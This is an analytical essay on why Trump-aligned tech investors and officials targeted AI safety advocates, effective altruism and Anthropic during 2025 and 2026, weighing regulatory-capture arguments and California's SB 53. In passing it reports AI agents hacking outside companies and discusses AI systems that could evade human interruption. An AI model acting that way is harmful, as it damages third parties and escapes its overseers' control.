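# Why AI safety advocates became a main political target of Silicon Valley's policy figures

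## The two sides and the question

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Since 2025, technology investors and officials around President Donald Trump have attacked the people who do this work, along with effective altruism, the movement that funded much of the early work. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that by September 2026 Trump himself was calling the danger "a hoax".

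The attacks puzzled some observers because the same investors and officials have other opponents who like technology much less than AI safety advocates do. Any explanation depends on who the two sides are, and people on both sides use the names for these groups loosely.

### How effective altruism came to AI

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some look for technical ways to make AI systems follow human instructions and values. Others press for laws, mostly on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Statutes usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. The movement's opponents call its members "doomers", a hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction.

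Effective altruism (EA) began with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating giving like a mathematical problem and working out which causes did the most good per dollar. The movement grew through universities, philanthropy and online communities during the 2010s, and its typical causes were malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

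The argument for moving from malaria to AI starts from the view that future people count as much as people alive now, which is roughly what effective altruists call longtermism. On that view, a catastrophe that ended humanity would not only kill everyone alive but also prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. An extra dollar or researcher should also achieve more if few people are already working on the danger. Many effective altruists concluded that advanced AI was such a danger. Longtermism is not strictly necessary to the argument, since somebody who expects dangerous systems within a decade has reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive.

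The largest funder in this story is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has directed more than $4 billion in grants, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the EA community itself among the recipients. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory and is now one of the largest AI companies.

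People followed too, and many of them joined AI companies rather than pressure groups. Forlini writes that effective altruists gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could both help humanity and cause harm. Someone who thought AI was worthless, or simply wanted it gone, would not usually take a job building it.

### A philosophy, some nonprofits and a company

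Effective altruists, safety groups and the AI company Anthropic overlap in staff, money and history but want different things. Critics often speak of them as if they were one organisation.

EA is a philosophy with a loose community around it, so nobody can sign a political deal on its behalf. Many of its adherents give to malaria charities and do nothing about AI. The community does have a recognisable profile. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.

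Three of the better-known safety nonprofits are the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, led by Dan Hendrycks; the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark founded and chairs; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Nate Soares. MIRI dates from 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can, so worry about AI catastrophe is older than EA. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, while other safety advocates would accept testing and disclosure rules.

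Anthropic is a commercial company that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei and its president is his sister Daniela. Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, but that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion and brought in more than $81 billion.

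The Center for AI Safety led a public attack on Anthropic one day before investors could start trading those shares. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, a technology Anthropic describes as dangerous, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. Tegmark and Soares signed it. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also said Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

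This is strong evidence that the nonprofits, or at least these three, are not a front for the company. But it came after most of the attacks, and it does not undo the shared history of staff and funders. The list of signatories is also strange because it includes Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement for building AI as fast as possible. The text accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and Verdon's camp has long made much the same complaint about regulatory capture, in which a company or group shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by burdening smaller rivals. A person can therefore be hostile to Anthropic without being hostile to AI safety, or the reverse.

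The distinction changes how one reads particular attacks. Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining of EA rhetoric that served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Although Hegseth named the philosophy, his complaint makes sense only about a company with something to sell to the Pentagon, because neither a malaria charity nor a research nonprofit is in a position to strong-arm the military.

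### The tech right and the populist right

The tech right consists of technology investors, founders and officials who are allied with the Trump administration and favour fast AI development and light regulation. Its best-known figure on AI policy is David Sacks, who founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. He spent the first year of Trump's second term as the White House "czar", or coordinating official, for AI and cryptocurrency. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, summarises the programme Sacks helped build as moving fast, removing regulation, and treating China rather than catastrophic risk as the overriding threat.

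Sacks has since left the White House staff but still advises the president and co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is also on the council (Fortune, March 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the title of AI czar in October 2026 (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

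Sriram Krishnan was the senior White House policy adviser on AI and helped shape the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. He left at the end of June 2026, planning to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. He has also been raising a venture fund of about $500 million to invest in AI, as The Information reported in *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. Unlike the others, Emil Michael still runs a government office, as the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He has called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian".

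The tech right has put much of its domestic effort into federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning a national law or policy that would override them. Its members argue that rules written for the largest laboratories also fall on startups and on developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer who has released such a model cannot take it back or watch how people use it, so a duty to prevent misuse is a heavier burden for that developer.

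The other relevant Republican camp is the populist right, made up of politicians and activists who distrust large technology companies, often over jobs, children and local communities. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is its most visible member on AI. The two camps have quarrelled before. Brady (2026) recalls in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* that Krishnan's appointment in 2024 caused controversy over his support for skilled immigration.

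They also offer the party different things. *The Devil You Know*, an October 2025 essay by Anton Leicht, a writer on AI politics, says the tech right supplies expertise, business connections, economic credibility and campaign money. It lacks voters in states that Republicans need to win. Leicht thinks this serves the tech right well while voters and politicians care little about an issue compared with others, and badly once they begin to care. When he wrote, jobs and child safety were already making AI an ordinary political issue. By then the tech right also had a $100 million super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

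### The puzzle

Leicht asked most clearly why Sacks, who had repeatedly denounced effective altruists and AI safety advocates, went after them first. The people who wanted to protect jobs from AI, or to restrict chatbots because of the harm they do today, had far more obvious "luddite tendencies". Leicht judged safety advocates to be "perhaps the least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp among the tech right's adversaries".

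The puzzle depends on that ranking, which is debatable. Leicht was comparing safety advocates with the tech right's other opponents, not with the average American, so the survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left does not refute him. It does suggest that a group can be the "least left-aligned" of those opponents and still lean left. Whether safety advocates are "pro-technology" is harder to settle. If the term describes an attitude, Leicht seems right, since many of them expect enormous benefits from AI and a good number of them build it. But an investor might care more about which group's proposals would do most to slow the best models. A halt to frontier training would hurt the leading laboratories far more than an age limit on chatbots. By that measure, some safety advocates are the tech right's most dangerous opponents, and it is much less puzzling that they became a main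 target.

Leicht also wanted the two sides to strike a deal in which safety advocates would accept federal preemption in return for regulation of frontier models, which gave him a reason to stress how close they already were. His observation could still be right, and he reports that Sacks's choice of enemy had puzzled other people too.

Five explanations are in circulation, and Leicht's essay contains versions of three of them (past mistakes, rivalry and low political cost):

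- The critics themselves say that safety advocates earned the hostility, by spreading exaggerated fears in support of rules that would entrench a few companies and hand the lead in AI to China.
- Another account puts the blame on the safety movement's own mistakes, including proposals that reached too far, hasty political alliances and its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor whom a court convicted of fraud.
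- Some see a feud inside Silicon Valley, in which investors and companies with a stake in one laboratory use politics against another.
- Leicht's preferred answer is that the attacks were politically cheap, because safety advocates had no allies of weight in the Republican Party who would hit back.
- A last group of observers points to organised industry campaigning, and can cite the finding of Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, that two of the three directors of one pro-AI political group are senior executives at Craft Ventures.

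All five assume that safety advocates were the main target, which also needs testing. The loudest quarrels were on podcasts and the social network X, where people who follow AI safety would notice every insult to it but could easily miss what the same speakers said about trade unions or state legislators. Ranking the targets by money or bills instead of insults might give a different order. The news also affects who gets attacked. The burst of attacks on EA in September 2026 came just after prominent figures in AI had called for slower development because of catastrophic risk, so officials who wanted to respond to that week's news had to answer that argument. Where "effective altruism" meant Anthropic, the main target may have been the company rather than safety advocates.

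Motives are even harder to judge. Sacks and Andreessen invest in technology for a living, and both may sincerely believe that safety regulation would damage the country. They would have reason to say the same things out of belief or financial interest, so an outsider can't tell from their statements which one is behind them. The same goes for an Anthropic executive who asks for rules that the company is well placed to meet. Each camp still makes claims about the other's motives. The hosts of *All-In* portrayed the alarm of September 2026 as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, Basu reports, while Forlini describes the attacks on EA as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it turns into law. Conduct can be better evidence than statements, including when the attacks began, what set them off, whom the attackers left alone, and how they responded when somebody offered them a compromise.

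## What was said and done in 2025 and 2026

### Anthropic and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The quarrel became public in October 2025 over an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, he argued that people who build AI have good reason to fear it, because developers grow these systems through training rather than designing each part. Clark wrote, "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand."

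Sacks, then the White House AI czar, answered on X on 14 October. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Both charges concern the company and its lobbying, and neither mentions effective altruism or the safety nonprofits.

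Clark said he found the attack perplexing because Anthropic agreed with many parts of the administration's AI policy. In a longer reply on 21 October, Amodei listed the company's work for the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and its support for much of the AI Action Plan. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law the company had backed exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He maintained the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

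Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the nature of the technology. That is one editor's judgement of character, though some of Anthropic's critics share it. Albergotti cites the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that the company's employees are sincerely worried but called its mission hypocritical because Anthropic builds what it warns about. In the same weeks, Sacks quarrelled with Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, and safety nonprofits complained about subpoenas from OpenAI.

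In November Sacks extended his criticism from one company to a movement. He argued in a post on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt found that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. They included Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She identified Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as by far the largest donor.

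Sacks also compared public opinion in China, where 83% of people thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, with that in the United States, where 39% did. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg in reply that the organisation believes technology has drastically improved human well-being and that AI has enormous potential. The spokesperson said that AI also poses "some unprecedented risks" and that leaders across the political spectrum share that view. The spokesperson objected to the portrayal of the funder as a merchant of doom but did not dispute the sum.

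The sum is large, but it does not measure what Sacks wanted it to. Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, so it includes technical research as well as advocacy, and Roytburg points out that Open Philanthropy had funded alignment research at AI companies. Bankman-Fried's giving had ended when his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. The polling figures are weaker evidence still. A gap between two countries does not show what caused it, and Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which published the same percentages from an Ipsos survey, reported that the American figure had risen four points since 2022. If the donors' money had been turning Americans against AI, one would expect the figure to have fallen, unless something else was raising it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and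 jobs, which are not what the donors talk about.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The defence agreement that Amodei had cited as proof of cooperation led to a much worse fight. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In late February Emil Michael, who handled the talks for the Pentagon, called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" on X.

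On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The complaint about EA rhetoric that Forlini quotes comes from that announcement.

Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily suspended the measures, writing that the government appeared to be punishing the company for taking a contract dispute to the public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The dispute was still unresolved in the autumn, when The American Bazaar's *Trump, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meet for White House dinner* (2026) listed Pentagon use among the continuing tensions.

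The defense secretary named effective altruism while punishing Anthropic, which is direct evidence of hostility toward the movement. It is less clear that the hostility caused the punishment. A contract clause triggered the dispute, and a supplier with no ties to EA might also have angered the Pentagon by telling it what it could not do. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. It had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic would not sign, so the two companies had not asked for the same thing. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force, which makes the treatment of Anthropic look partly personal. Lin's reasoning concerned retaliation for public criticism, not for a philosophy.

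### From Humans First to the model withdrawal

In the spring, critics on the right turned on Humans First, a group campaigning to win Trump's supporters over to regulating AI. In May more than 60 figures loyal to the president, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists' role in founding the group led some Trump allies to ask whether it was "astroturf", a moneyed interest posing as a grassroots campaign. Sacks dismissed Humans First as a grab for power and censorship, and promoted an essay by the writer Jordan Schachtel, who claimed that effective altruists had infiltrated the right.

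This attack targeted safety advocates directly, rather than through an AI company as the October post had. The group it targeted had also begun to recruit from within the Republican coalition.

The administration then moved partway toward what the letter had requested. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what technology may leave the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) noted that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and concluded that the administration was running a licensing system in practice.

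No public evidence ties the withdrawal to hostility toward safety advocates. It was natural to suspect a grudge after February, but the suspicion rests only on the fact that Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request. Differences between the models or the companies' responses may explain that contrast. The withdrawal also resembled a policy many safety advocates want, since the government had kept powerful models off the market until it was satisfied.

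In July Sacks again attacked Anthropic over its commercial interests, not over extinction risk. Some people in the American industry wanted to treat Chinese open-weight models as the product of intellectual property theft. Sacks said on *All-In* that this would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". His examples, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), were the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and trained it further on their own data.

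### The resignation and the calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. The Associated Press reported his resignation the next day in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Newsday, 2026).

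Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of the thread within five days, 28 times as many as for safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Paddo also reported that Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%.

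Amodei then partly sided with Coxon. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, and he published an essay on pacing AI development. He wanted the leading companies to slow down together, with government safeguards. Less favorably, paddo read the essay as a plan to keep building.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk joined him in calling for slower development, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Altman described the right course as "a narrow middle path", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). So the demand that set off the September attacks came from the heads of competing companies, most of whom are not regarded as effective altruists.

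That week on *All-In*, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation, and linked it to the election season and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big laboratories. On 13 September he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted product liability lawsuits, rather than a government approval regime, to discipline AI companies. In an interview that week for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

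By 16 September David Sacks was suggesting that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Amodei's quick agreement and essay fit that suspicion, but they fit equally well with a chief executive who had to respond to a thread that was all over the internet and who had been giving similar warnings for years. Coxon had also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, an odd thing for the company to arrange while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

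Sacks replied to the warning in two different ways. In his advice on liability, he accepted that a laboratory may have honest reasons to slow down and disputed only what the government should do about it. His suggestion of an orchestrated plot made the content of the warning irrelevant. Trump took up the second reply.

### "The whole thing is a hoax"

On 13 September Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development and said he did not want to give up the American lead over China, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he went further in a series of posts on Truth Social. In one he alleged a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and in another he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also insisted that he was not downplaying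 the risk.

In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump listed fear of AI among supposed hoaxes, alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. He also attacked Amodei by name, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*.

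That same Monday he called the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference that grew out of Sacks's podcast, during a live interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On speakerphone, he told thousands of investors, founders and executives that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the danger was a hoax.

Trump's own targets that day were Amodei, the other executives who had asked for restraint, Democrats, and people he claimed were conspiring against data centres. Opposition to data centres extends well beyond the AI safety movement. Many opponents are concerned about electricity bills, water and land, and some are Republican voters. Trump portrayed them all as part of one plot. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, summarises his reasons for opposing a slowdown as competition with China and a preference for minimal regulation,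 and adds that his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

A week later, on 21 September, Trump again mocked the people who had predicted that "we'll all be dead", and he promised to speed up what he now called "super intelligence" (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026).

### The campaign against effective altruism

The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Michael went on Fox News and blamed the push for AI safety on a "deep-rooted ideology", Scribner reported. The post came from DoWCTO, the account of the department's chief technology officer. Michael holds that position, and he had fought Anthropic over its contract seven months earlier. Sacks revived the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and now counted former Biden officials among its members.

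Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, placed the Pentagon's post within a wider effort to promote AI online that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A campaign takes some planning, so the post is less likely to have been just a staff member's joke. Somebody in government evidently thought the phrase would work on an audience that had mostly never heard of EA.

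The fullest statement of the case was a memo that circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. They report that a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it with the president in mind. The adviser argued that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to some effective altruists' interest in whether shrimp are conscious.

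In the rest of the memo, the adviser turned from the philosophy to Anthropic. The adviser listed Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety, among the people who had built the EA network, and labelled a passage on these ties "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not connect them directly to Amodei. The memo mentioned Bankman-Fried too, without stating any link between him and those issues.

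People around the president also told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. One source close to the administration called him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation" at odds with the president's agenda. Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting with Trump, and officials had advised against it. A senior official explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

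Anthropic had been trying to distance itself from the effective altruism (EA) label for some time. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document that sets out Claude's values, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Some people outside Trump's circle also disliked the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

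The memo is the best evidence from this period that someone deliberately chose effective altruism (EA) as a target. Its author picked out the beliefs most likely to repel conservative voters, and most of those beliefs have nothing to do with how to regulate AI. The memo also suggests that its author used EA to attack Anthropic. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had asked for a slowdown too, but Amodei had the EA connections and had spent a year fighting with the administration. Still, the memo's circulation in the White House does not mean the White House adopted it, and Curi and Caputo do not report that Trump read it.

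### From the dinner to December

On Sunday 27 September, three days after the memo became public, Trump had dinner with Amodei. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted that Amodei had called for safeguards that Trump had rejected. An Agence France-Presse report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic CEO Amodei to Dine with Trump at White House* (2026), described the background as "months of open conflict". Hours before the dinner, Trump had summed up his view of AI as "Let's go and let's win", which became the title of Constantin's *Let's go and let's win* (2026).

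Trump had been willing to meet a man he had attacked by name two weeks earlier, but his next steps did not suggest that the dinner had changed his mind. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "The Era of Super Intelligence". Safety advocates have long used nearly the same term for what they fear most. Axios described the change as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to "shed AI's toxic branding", as quoted in Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026). On 8 October Trump posted that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY!", though most of his own officials had used the term until the week before.

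In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (October 2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

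The known facts do not link the subpoenas to hostility toward safety advocates. The investigation started before the September campaign, and it covers OpenAI, which had stayed on much better terms with the administration. It examines whether AI companies have been careful enough, a question safety advocates also ask. Anthropic has said the investigation may bring significant costs, and an official who disliked Amodei could use a legitimate inquiry to hurt him, but so far that motive is conjecture.

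Sacks returned to arguing over the details of legislation. On 17 October he wrote on X that "a new Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress. He said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The text of his post is in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

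He objected to the draft's threshold for frontier models, which was 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs). These are the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer, and the total used to train a model is a rough measure of its scale. Training a leading model now takes about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper.

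At the end of November Amodei called for federal legislation on AI safety, citing biological attacks, widespread job losses and the loss of human control. Sacks responded on 30 November with the same objection to the threshold, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small developers. He had also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, but this time he was disputing a number that could be changed in a draft bill.

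## The critics' own case: regulatory capture and a dangerous ideology

When Sacks objected to the 10²⁵ threshold in late 2026, he applied an argument Marc Andreessen had published three years earlier. Most of that argument does not depend on anyone in the AI safety movement being dishonest.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two kinds of supporters. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made the most money while the legal shops were shut.

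Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI, using Prohibition in the 1920s as his example. His Baptists are the people who believe AI may destroy humanity, and he accepts that they are sincere. His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a few AI vendors and kept out startups and open-source competitors.

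Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because they know exactly what they want and the Baptists are naive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the largest American banks had been growing for decades before 2010 and might have kept growing under any law. Still, regulation plausibly favors big banks, because they can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more customers than small banks can.

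He also says that the pattern holds "even when the Baptists are right", so it is hard to rebut his model by vouching for people's characters. Albergotti may well be right that Clark and Amodei believe what they say, but sincere executives can still support a law that ruins their competitors. A law may also be good even though companies profit from it, as when seat belt makers profit from a law requiring seat belts.

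Andreessen attacks the Baptists' motives anyway. He calls AI risk a "cult" and argues that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. That standard would also disqualify Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups. A person's income is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it is weak evidence that the argument is wrong.

Andreessen's main argument against the danger itself is that fear of killer AI is a "category error". He writes that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a program does not have to be alive to work toward an outcome. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, yet it still finds ways around an opponent who is trying to stop it from winning. Whether future systems will pursue harmful outcomes that people can't interrupt is disputed, and the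 fact that AI isn't alive does not settle the question.

His argument is stronger when he asks what would prove the fear wrong and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Someone who predicts catastrophe without naming any earlier warning sign gives legislators very little to base policy on.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen added that slowing AI would lead to deaths from disease and accidents that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. Many effective altruists also count the lives that a decision fails to save, but they would include the deaths that AI might cause. Andreessen can leave those out only because he has already ruled out an AI catastrophe, on the grounds that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

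### Who pays under California's law

In October 2025, Sacks attacked Anthropic with a claim about its motives and a claim about damage to startups, the second of which is easier to check.

Many rules cost large and small firms roughly the same amount to follow. If compliance takes a few lawyers and engineers, at $1 million a year, it uses 20% of revenue at a firm that brings in $5 million and 0.02% at one that brings in $5 billion. Some small firms would close and others would never start. The large firm also pays the $1 million, but it comes out ahead if it gains more than that from customers who would otherwise have chosen those competitors.

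An exemption for small firms reverses the effect. The firm earning $5 million then pays nothing while the large one still pays $1 million, which slightly favours the small firm. So the charge against Anthropic depends heavily on which firms a law exempts.

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, uses two thresholds. It applies to "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the federal draft that Sacks attacked. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

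| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Has not trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | None of the frontier-model duties |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a basic report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; do not punish whistleblowers |
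| Above 10²⁶ operations, revenue over $500 million | All of the above, and also publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; report to the state on risks from internal use; give staff an anonymous reporting channel. Fines reach $1 million per violation |

Amodei's statement that the law exempts firms below $500 million was therefore nearly right. A startup with rich investors and few customers could cross the computing threshold and have to meet the lighter duties, but there cannot be many such startups, because the computing is expensive. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The firm in the example, which earns $5 million, could not pay for that out of revenue. If it adapts somebody else's open-weight model, as Sacks's examples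 Thinking Machines and Cursor did, only its own computing counts toward the frontier developer threshold. For a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million compliance cost is 0.2% of revenue.

The safety framework is also a partial answer to Andreessen's question about the danger zone. A large developer must write down the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer picks the thresholds, so they may be too loose, but outsiders can at least compare its conduct with the document.

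Small firms could still suffer indirectly. A large developer may raise prices or write contracts that require customers to report problems. It may also decide that releasing open-weight models is no longer worth the legal risk, and startups would then lose a free source of models. This last effect is probably the most serious, but it is hard to measure because it would consist of models that companies chose not to release.

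Sacks also worries that a "patchwork" of state laws could make the United States lose the AI race, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). A startup that is exempt in California may not be exempt elsewhere, and it has to pay a lawyer to find out. Some state laws do apply to much smaller companies. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination imposed duties on businesses that merely use AI in decisions about jobs or loans. But that act was about bias and had little to do with catastrophic risk, so it is odd to hold Anthropic "principally responsible" for all the state legislation.

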